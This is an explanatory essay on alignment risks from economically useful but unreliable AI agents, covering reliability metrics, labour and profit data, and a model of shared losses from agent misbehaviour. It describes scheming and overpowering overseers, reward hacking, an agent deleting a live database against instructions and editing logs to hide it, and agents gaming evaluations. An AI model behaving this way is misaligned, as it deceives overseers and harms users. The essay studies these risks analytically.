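# Alignment risks from AI that is economically transformative but unreliable

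## What does it mean for AI to be economically transformative but brittle?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task by itself in many steps, such as reading files, running code, searching the web and changing database records. Agents in late 2026 often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day. The same agent may then fail at a small task because a customer typed "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives those two phrasings as an example. Many of the 15 models tested, the newest from mid-2026, still did worse when the researchers reworded a task without changing its meaning.

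This mixture of skill and fragility matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers and users want. A capable but unreliable system could go wrong in different ways from the system described in the best-known accounts of AI risk, which is very capable and consistently pursues a wrong goal.

AI is economically transformative when it can do enough paid work to change how much of the economy operates, whether or not it does every task well. Electricity changed the economy in this sense, although factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to become more productive with it, as *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recounts. A system is brittle when it performs well in many cases but fails unpredictably when the wording or the conditions change, or when someone runs it again.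 Even a system that proves hard theorems can be brittle. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for such a system's mix of abilities, which are far above people's on some tasks and below them on others.

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, which surprises people who expect software to repeat itself. Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent the same task five times and turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output where the settings allowed it. Results still varied because of rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

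### Three weaknesses

Robustness means performing equally well when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter. An agent is not robust if, for example, it breaks when a database returns its columns in a new order. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. This measure is separate from raw ability, because an agent that drops from 80 tasks in 100 to 60 scores 0.75, and so does a much weaker one that drops from 40 to 30.

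Transfer means correctly applying a learned skill or rule in a kind of situation that did not come up in training. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its training inputs recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model had partly learned to find cases that doctors had already found.

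Self-knowledge is a system's accuracy about what it knows, what it can do and what it has done. An agent that reports a refund it never sent is wrong about what it has done. One measure of self-knowledge is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. If a system is well calibrated, tasks it marks "80% sure" succeed 80% of the time. Another measure is discrimination, which is giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. An agent that states 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its stated confidence doesn't help a user find the 10% that failed.

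A system can have any one of these weaknesses without the others. A customer-service agent might mishandle "end my plan" but mark the result as doubtful, and cope with new types of contract when customers use the usual words. Only its robustness is poor. A self-driving system might handle rain and glare equally well but have to hand over control on an unfamiliar kind of street because it can't drive there, which is a weakness in transfer. A translation system might be consistent across wordings and good on new subjects, yet express the same high confidence in its few bad sentences as in its many good ones. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under conditions like those of live use, treats repeatability, tolerance of rewording and recovery from technical faults as separate dimensions, because an agent can have one and lack another. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models recovered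 well from failed tool calls while many remained sensitive to paraphrase, roughly the reverse of what one would expect from a human assistant.

### The coherent agent with a wrong goal

A coherent agent is a system whose actions across time and situations serve one stable set of goals. Suppose such an agent can plan and has a goal its designers did not intend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set out the usual argument about how it would behave, which they trace to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Whatever the final goal is, resources and influence raise the chance of reaching it, so the agent has a reason to gather them even if nobody told it to. For almost any goal, it also has a reason to stop overseers from switching it off or retraining it toward another goal, since either would probably leave its present goal unmet. This pattern is called instrumental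 convergence because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The incentive is strongest for goals without limits in time and space, such as "maximize pleasure", and presumably slight for "have fun tonight". The agent would have a reason to overpower its overseers once it could, and to hide its aims from them until then. Deliberately hiding one's aims in order to pursue them later is called scheming.

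The argument relies on coherence, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objection that advanced AI may not have much of it. Training could produce many competing habits, each triggered by context, with no single overall goal. They reply that such a system could still plan, because planning is useful for so many tasks, and that a system that plans will recognize the value of power. Even habits without planning could include grabbing resources if training rewarded that. These replies are reasonable, but a tendency that appears only in some contexts is very different from a plan held over months, which the more frightening scenarios seem to require. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible, and think that settling it would take extensive empirical evidence.

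The two pictures differ in the kind of errors the AI makes. Bias is the part of error that stays the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Suppose an agent owes a customer a refund of $100. If it pays $110 every time, the error is all bias. If it pays $110 on half the runs and $90 on the other half, the average squared error is still 100, but it is all variance. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the agent that always pays $110 and 1 for the agent that alternates between $110 and $90. For an agent that pays $120 half the time and $100 otherwise, it is 0.5. A coherent agent with a wrong goal should have an error-incoherence near 0, at least on matters relevant to that goal.

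### Could not, did not, or did it for someone else

A capability failure occurs when the system cannot do the task. Misalignment occurs when it can do the task but does something other than what its designers or users want. Misuse occurs when it does what someone intending harm wants it to do.

AI can be misaligned without scheming. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. In goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in a new situation. For example, a clean-up agent trained on archives where every old file was junk might go on skilfully deleting old files in an archive where those are the valuable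 ones.

Misalignment makes misuse harder because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, people cannot carry out a plan with a system that does not reliably follow their instructions. Brittleness should also make misuse harder, but less so when the misuser can tolerate many failures. For example, a fraudster who sends a million messages does not need each one to work.

Brittleness makes it harder to tell capability failure from misalignment. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the incident as one reason for studying reliability. When an agent deletes data its user told it to keep, the deletion alone is consistent with all three kinds of failure, so an investigator needs more evidence to tell which one occurred.

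The easiest check is to restore the data and run the agent another twenty times, varying the wording of the instruction. If it deletes the data in three runs with no visible pattern, that suggests brittleness. If it deletes the data in nearly every run where deletion makes a failing test pass, and stops when the test no longer rewards deletion, the agent is probably gaming its score. The logs may show that the instruction had dropped out of the model's context, or that the agent treated the live database as a test copy, and either would point to a capability failure. An investigator can also ask the agent, in a fresh session, which commands the rule forbids. A correct answer shows that it could recognise the rule when asked, but not that it applied the rule while working on another task. If an outsider had hidden an instruction to delete the data in a web page the agent read, the case would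 be misuse.

Concealment is the hardest behavior to interpret. An agent that edits the log to remove the deletion, and does so again when the situation is repeated, appears to be scheming. An agent that only reports that all is well may have poor self-knowledge. Reading the agent's written reasoning helps only somewhat because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, nobody knows how accurately it reflects the computation inside the model.

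Reliability scores will not settle the question either. Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by how often an agent breaks constraints and how severe the consequences are, regardless of the cause. They do not assess whether the agent's values are aligned, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user would reject.

### Where the idea comes from

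Doubts that advanced AI will be a single coherent agent predate today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry but only has to turn one text into another and then stop. It has no use for resources beyond what the task requires, or for surviving after the task is done. Progress also doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself, because some services can develop, test and upgrade others. Separate systems can also criticise each other's proposals.

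Drexler acknowledges that his report leaves a good deal open. He draws "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, allows that linked services might start to behave like an agent, and expects that people will build general agents anyway unless someone prevents it. Bad actors could also use the services. Language models have since combined many of the services he imagined as specialised products into one general system. Drexler also expects that a stable product with a specific purpose will be easy to test thoroughly before release, and that diverse systems will catch one another's mistakes. This mutual checking fails when brittle systems have correlated errors, meaning that they make errors on the same cases.

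Drexler's AI services were bounded, but nothing in his model made them erratic. The idea that AI might be erratic entered the debate in 2023, when a machine-learning researcher proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that smarter entities behave less coherently. The evidence was a small survey of scientists. Four of them listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and AI models. Five ranked the entities by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Among animals, institutions and AI models alike, those ranked as smarter were also ranked as less coherent. If this holds for future AI, its failures should resemble industrial accidents more than a takeover, and should be noticeable early.

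These were the opinions of a few people, and the six who ranked coherence disagreed widely. Critics replied that the raters may have confused coherence with simplicity, since a thermostat looks consistent only because it does so little. They added that people are also incoherent and still dominate other species. According to the proposal itself, ability might grow faster than coherence falls, in which case a less coherent system would still get more done. Later experiments measured AI models' errors directly.

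Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform work over decades, because people must first build applications around new methods and then reorganise firms to use them. They describe a "capability-reliability gap" and give self-driving cars as an example. These took more than two decades to develop because a car cannot learn by crashing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their 2025 follow-up, adds that the forecast does not depend on capabilities ceasing to improve. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a coherent agent pursues a wrong goal, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out, much as further observation settled whether a particular asteroid would hit the Earth.

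They did not say what comes after the world they describe, and they put no probabilities on it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, holds to the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself recursively. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were describing alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defences, with resilience as the most neglected part. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of their theses, including that AI will diffuse slowly, that people can control AI without aligning it, and that "speculative" risks can be set aside.

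Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably on lesser work, so one that takes commands too literally or lacks common sense drops out early. This is the part of their case that matters most for brittle systems, and it is plausible for a system that makes the same mistake every time. But a brittle agent may pass early trials when a task is worded one way and fail on the job when it is worded another way, in which case its record on lesser work is weaker evidence of reliability than the employer thinks.

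## Why would unreliable AI be given consequential work?

A firm can profit from an agent that often fails if the successes are worth more than the failures cost. So although Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand a record of reliable performance, that record may not have to be very good. Freelance work illustrates this well because each project has a price and a client who accepts or rejects the result.

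### What AI can do for pay, and what it does so far

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Most of the projects came from professionals on the platform Upwork. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where at least two evaluators judge that the agent met the brief at least as well as the professional did and that a reasonable client would accept the work.

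In October 2025 the best agent on the index, Manus, scored 2.5%. Much of the rejected work failed in basic ways. About 36% of what the agents delivered was incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and some videos ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it released in November 2026, lists a score of 41.3%, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the best model still fails on nearly six projects in ten. The index also leaves out work that involves talking with the client or belonging to a team.

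A manager would find it hard to guess which projects AI will fail at. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take professionals longer. The models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

AI use is widespread but mostly light. The latest Census Bureau figure, reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), is that 25.0% of US establishments use AI. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used it around the start of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among US workers, 52% used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026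 and 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Gallup found that these users used it mainly for writing and editing (51%) and for search or research (49%), while only 16% used it for automation.

The effect on profits is smaller still. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people, over a third of them at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% called the impact significant and put it at 5% of profit or more. Time savings are also concentrated, with 9% of workers accounting for more than half of all the hours saved in *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026),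 a survey of 38,375 US adults. Lichtenberg notes that AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far has been in building data centres. None of this amounts to a transformed economy, but scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising quickly enough that one could follow.

### When an unreliable agent pays

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and each success is worth *V* to the firm. A failure that nobody catches costs *L*. The firm can pay *c* to check each result, which catches a share *d* of the failures, and it throws away whatever it catches. A share (1 − *p*) of tasks fail, and (1 − *d*) of those failures get through, so the firm gains on average when

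*pV* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c* > 0.

Suppose a firm uses an agent, without checking its work, for a task worth $100, and the agent succeeds nine times in ten. Its successes bring in an average of $90 per task. If each failure does $2,000 of damage, failures cost an average of $200 per task, so society as a whole loses an average of $110 each time the firm uses the agent. But if the firm bears only $500 of that damage and customers or strangers bear the rest, failures cost the firm an average of $50 per task, and it gains $40.

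The same gap distorts the decision about checking. Suppose a check that catches 80% of failures costs $45 per task.

| Average result per task | No check | $45 check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, bearing $500 per failure | +$40 | +$35 |
| Society, bearing $2,000 per failure | −$110 | +$5 |

The check would make the whole deployment worthwhile for society, and the firm does better without it.

The firm needs to know *p* to apply this rule, but trials of a brittle agent can overstate it. If the success rate on the job is 80% instead of 90%, the firm's expected gain of $40 becomes a loss of $20. The firm may not find out for some time if the failures are rare or slow to surface.

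The rule also explains why a system that fails more often than not can be worth using. On a $200 freelance project, an agent with a 41.3% success rate saves the client $82.60 per attempt on average. If the client catches every failure before it does harm, the attempt is worthwhile as long as running the agent and checking its work cost less than that. The index's evaluators took only 11.4 minutes on average to check a project, though they had a professional's version to compare it with, which a real client would not. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. An attempt would be worthwhile at $50 but not at $150.

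### Where use starts, and why it spreads

Unreliable systems suit work that is easy to check, can be attempted again and allows mistakes to be reversed easily. Easy checking lowers *c* and makes a high *d* practical, as in software with good automated tests. Repetition makes up for a low *p*. If half of all attempts succeed and a test catches every failure, five independent attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. This works when the errors are mostly variance, since an agent with a strong bias will fail the same way all five times. Reversibility lowers *L*, since a bad draft can be deleted, while a mistaken bank transfer may be impossible to recover. Most current use fits this description, because someone who asks for a draft or a search usually reads the result.

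Falling prices increase the use of AI further. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Claude Fable 5.2 than for the previous version, and about 20% of respondents to the McKinsey survey said that operating costs limited their use of AI. But an hour of human checking costs as much as before. As the rest of the task gets cheaper, checking becomes the largest expense and the obvious one to cut.

Firms could automate the checking too, but AI judges are not yet good enough to replace people on work like this. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it on older models until its acceptance rate matched that of human reviewers. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when humans had accepted 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. Anyone who opened the 3D model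 could see the difference, but a judge that cannot reliably use the design software would miss it.

Competition also discourages checking. In the table, the firm that pays for the check earns $5 less per task than a rival that doesn't. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careful firm has to skip the check too or accept lower profits. Firms are also taking on work that they used to leave to specialists. In the McKinsey survey, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Software built in-house lacks the other customers who would usually have found faults in a bought product.

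As AI becomes more reliable, firms also give it riskier work. At a success rate of 90%, the firm in the example breaks even without checking when an uncaught failure costs it $900. At 99%, it breaks even at $9,900. An agent that fails a tenth as often can therefore be profitable on tasks where each failure costs eleven times as much. On the riskiest tasks the firm accepts, the average cost of failure per task barely changes, rising from $90 to $99.

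### When firms share the loss

Some failures hurt many firms at once, for instance when a disruption spreads through systems they all use. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, presents an economic model of this case.

The model has a very large number of identical firms. Each owns some AI capacity and hands it to an agent, which uses part of it for production and diverts the rest to something the owner does not want, such as passing performance evaluations without delivering the software. The agent's objective is the firm's expected profit plus a score from the diverted work, and each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score. The owner knows all this but cannot control the split, and hires workers after the agent has made it. Total diversion across all firms, *X*, determines the probability *q* of a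 common loss that destroys part of everyone's output:

*q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*),

where ξ is the sensitivity of the risk to diversion.

Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws the agents back to it. But diversion also makes a common loss more likely, which lowers expected profits without affecting the agents' score, so diversion becomes relatively more attractive. With one set of illustrative numbers, the same economy can end up with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. The formula gives a probability of a common loss of roughly 14% in the first case and 99% in the second.

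Investors in the model know the probability of a common loss and value AI capacity less because of it. But they take that probability as given, because one firm among so many cannot noticeably change it. If 1,000 equal firms each add $1,000 to the economy's expected losses, each firm bears $1 of the harm it causes and $999 of the harm the others cause. Only the $1 depends on what the firm does. In the model's basic version, under conditions that Pinter sets out, firms therefore install too much AI, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

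That result depends on the set-up. If final products need both software and devices, more AI in device-making can make software so scarce and expensive that the software agents return to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example of this case, the market installs too little AI in one of the two sectors. This effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. If firms hire before the agents divide their capacity, wages no longer give firms a reason to overinvest, but the shared risk still does. Risk no longer feeds back into diversion if a common loss cuts the agents' score as much as it cuts profits, although each firm still endangers the others.

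When every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the benefit. Moving money from AI capacity into verification can work better. To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion and a single equilibrium. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and the values are language models' guesses rather than measurements.

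The investors' reasoning about shared risk applies to brittle AI as long as one firm's errors can damage others. But prices do not restrain ordinary error. The model does not count an honest attempt that fails as diversion, and lower wages will not make an agent that misreads instructions at random misread them less often.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

The usual reply is that a firm cannot leave other people to bear $1,500 of a $2,000 loss, because courts make it pay, insurers charge it for the risk, and customers leave. In the example, these pressures don't have to make the firm bear the whole loss to change its decision. If it bears $600 of each failure instead of $500, the $45 check becomes worth buying, because the firm earns $33 per task with it and $30 without. If it bears more than $900, it will not use the agent unchecked.

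Firms already face some liability for their AI's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares, rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the customer about C$812. Few people will bring a case over so little, so a firm that slightly harms thousands of customers may pay only a handful of them. Very large losses raise a different problem, which the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. A firm with $1 million in assets has little reason to treat a $100 million accident as worse than a $1 million one. A loss across the whole economy would exceed most firms' assets, and victims would struggle to trace it to any one firm.

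An insurer that expects to pay for failures can insist on safeguards and charge careless firms more, but some insurers would rather not cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A firm whose policy includes such an exclusion bears those losses itself. That gives it a reason to be careful if it has much to lose, but no insurer is inspecting its safeguards.

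Reputation matters most when a failure is visible and plainly one company's fault. A wrong figure in a back-office report doesn't attract the attention that a robotaxi accident does. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in an accident, and Cruise lost its California driverless permits within weeks. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, though it cited cost and competition.

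Slow adoption might be a sign of caution, but fear of liability does not seem to be the main reason for it. If it were, the firms with the most to lose should hold back the most. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 22% of smaller ones. However, large firms can also afford more checking, so they may be both bolder and more careful, and the survey cannot show how much each contributes to the difference.

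## Has reliability kept up with capability?

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which shows that it can solve very hard problems, but not how consistently it does so across problems or repeated attempts. A model searching for a proof can fail a thousand times, because it needs only one attempt that passes a proof checker. An agent that issues refunds has to get nearly all of them right, often with no automatic check on its work.

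AI companies see this unevenness in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how much coding agents speed up the company's work and where they still do badly. The agents finish 46% of the tasks researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

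Models seem to find work that calls for judgement even harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can grade the attempt. That can only be part of the explanation, because a computer can run and test inference code too.

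### What happened to the old tests

Claims that AI reasoning is brittle are often based on tests from 2024 and 2025, and newer models do much better on at least some of those tests. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so the test measures transfer. People average 64.2%. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%. Google has released stronger models since. A high score on one type of puzzle is still limited evidence of transfer in general, because developers can train their models on many similar puzzles.

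Another worry from that period was that trivial changes to a question would make a model fail. In 2024, researchers at Apple found that adding one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems could cut a model's accuracy by as much as 65%. The nearest recent test is milder, since it rewords a task without adding a distraction. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the latest scores from the study by Rabanser and colleagues, covers models released up to mid-2026. The six most accurate agents lost between 5% and 16% of their successes when the researchers reworded the tasks. That is a much smaller problem than the one in 2024, but still a higher failure rate than a firm would accept from a human clerk.

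### How jagged is a model?

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a single number for how uneven a model's abilities are. They first express its score on each task as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations by which it beats or trails the human average:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

They cap each *z*-score, for example at 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped scores across all *N* tasks:

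*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ],

where *z̄* is their average. A model that beats people by the same margin at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that trails them by the same margin at everything.

Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1.

| | Mathematics | *z* | Visual puzzles | *z* | Average *z* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
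| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model scores higher and more evenly on these two tasks. But with only two tasks, the index is half the gap between their scores, and a different pair could have given almost any result. This pair also pushes the index down as models improve. A perfect score in the mathematics competition is a *z*-score of only 2.50, so Gemini had little room to improve there while its puzzle score caught up. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however uneven it was on other tasks.

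The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics score compares it with mathematics experts. If the comparison were with ordinary adults, the score would probably reach the cap of 3, and the two indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3. Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method, and leave measuring real models to later research.

The paper gives two opposing views of how jaggedness affects safety. In the first, a system with superhuman skill at coding or science but little common sense is dangerous because it may pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, which the paper calls the "Golem Problem". In the second, a jagged system is safer than a smooth one because it cannot carry out a plan that needs many different skills unless people supply the skills it lacks. Planning a biological attack, for instance, requires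 both reasoning and specialist knowledge. If the second view is right, the fall in jaggedness from 1.50 to 0.91 is a bad sign.

Which reading applies depends on which abilities the AI lacks. An agent that cannot plan beyond a day will have to come back to a person for instructions, but one that cannot recognise an absurd order will carry it out without that weakness prompting it to consult anyone. Dependence on human help also protects people only if someone competent is there to give it, and firms have reasons to economise on such staff. Morris and colleagues add that users who see a model do something brilliant may overestimate how well it does everything else.

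The jaggedness index does not measure repeatability. A model could score 0 on it and still fail half of its attempts at the same task.

### Running the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from capability, using twelve metrics in four groups that they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
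| Robustness | Success despite tool failures; despite changes of format; despite rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint; how severe the breach is |

The Brier score here is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because averaging it in would hide a rare catastrophe.

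They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They kept 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Besides running each task five times, they tried five rewordings, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished, and a language model judged whether it had broken any rules.

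The first version of the formula for outcome consistency was cruder than intended. It was 1 minus the ratio of the sample variance of an agent's results on a task to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With *K* runs, the squared deviations add up to *Kp*(1 − *p*), and the sample variance is that sum divided by *K* − 1, so the ratio is *K*/(*K* − 1) whenever the results are mixed, whatever the value of *p*. For five runs, the ratio is 1.25 and the score is −0.25, which the software raised to 0. If all five runs agree, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. Averaged over tasks, the score was therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. That share is useful, but on any one task, an agent that succeeds four times in five gets the same score as one that succeeds three times in five. Princeton University's *Methodology* page still shows the old formula.

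Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final paper uses (2*p* − 1)² instead, so scores from the February preprint, which covered 14 models, can't be compared with the current scores, which cover 15. The new formula gives slightly inflated scores when there are only five runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will average 0.20 rather than 0, because chance often produces a lopsided split between successes and failures.

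Four of the 15 agents on the tracker show how differently the metrics behave:

| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Rewording | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The most accurate agent's outcome consistency of 0.85 means that it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between 16% and 23% of tasks, depending on how the runs split. The weakest agent is almost as consistent, because it fails at most tasks every time. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order, which makes it harder to audit their work against a fixed procedure. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues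 suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

Agents have become better calibrated, especially the Claude models. Discrimination, the chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent on the tracker scores only 0.54.

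Newer models also break rules less often. The six most accurate agents complied with every constraint on at least 94% of tasks, and the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues describe most breaches as low to moderate in severity, but in the tracker's data, the average breach was of medium severity or worse for ten of the 15 agents. For the most compliant agents, that average rests on very few cases.

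### How far has reliability lagged?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The gains are not negligible, since the six agents with the highest success rates also have the six highest reliability scores. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls from 83% to 20%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

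However, about four fifths of that improvement comes from the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at judging when it is right. An agent that claimed to be 100% sure of everything would have a Brier score equal to its success rate. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and has a Brier score of 0.81. These agents barely differ on the other two dimensions, with overall consistency at 0.77 against 0.72 and robustness at 0.97 against 0.92. So reliability may lag further behind capability than the overall score suggests.

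The consistency score may also understate progress, because an agent that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds. If consistency stays level while the success rate rises from 17% to 80%, most of the consistent failures have become consistent successes, which is a great improvement for anyone who depends on the agent.

Some of the unreliability that the researchers first measured came from problems with the tests. Faulty answer keys in τ-bench had made agents that were confident and right look overconfident, so calibration improved when the researchers removed the affected tasks. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty keys don't explain those weaknesses. On GAIA, every spreadsheet task had failed because a piece of software was missing. The researchers also found and closed three ways for agents to reach the answers, including through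 copies of the test online.

The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are a generation or more behind the best models of late 2026. Neither was more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA. The study's two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and agents run with deliberate randomness may be less consistent than those tested.

### How long a task can AI finish?

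*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI itself usually works several times faster. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

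GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. So a manager who wanted four successes in five had to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. METR (2026) gives the formula for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that 1/β is about 1.23.

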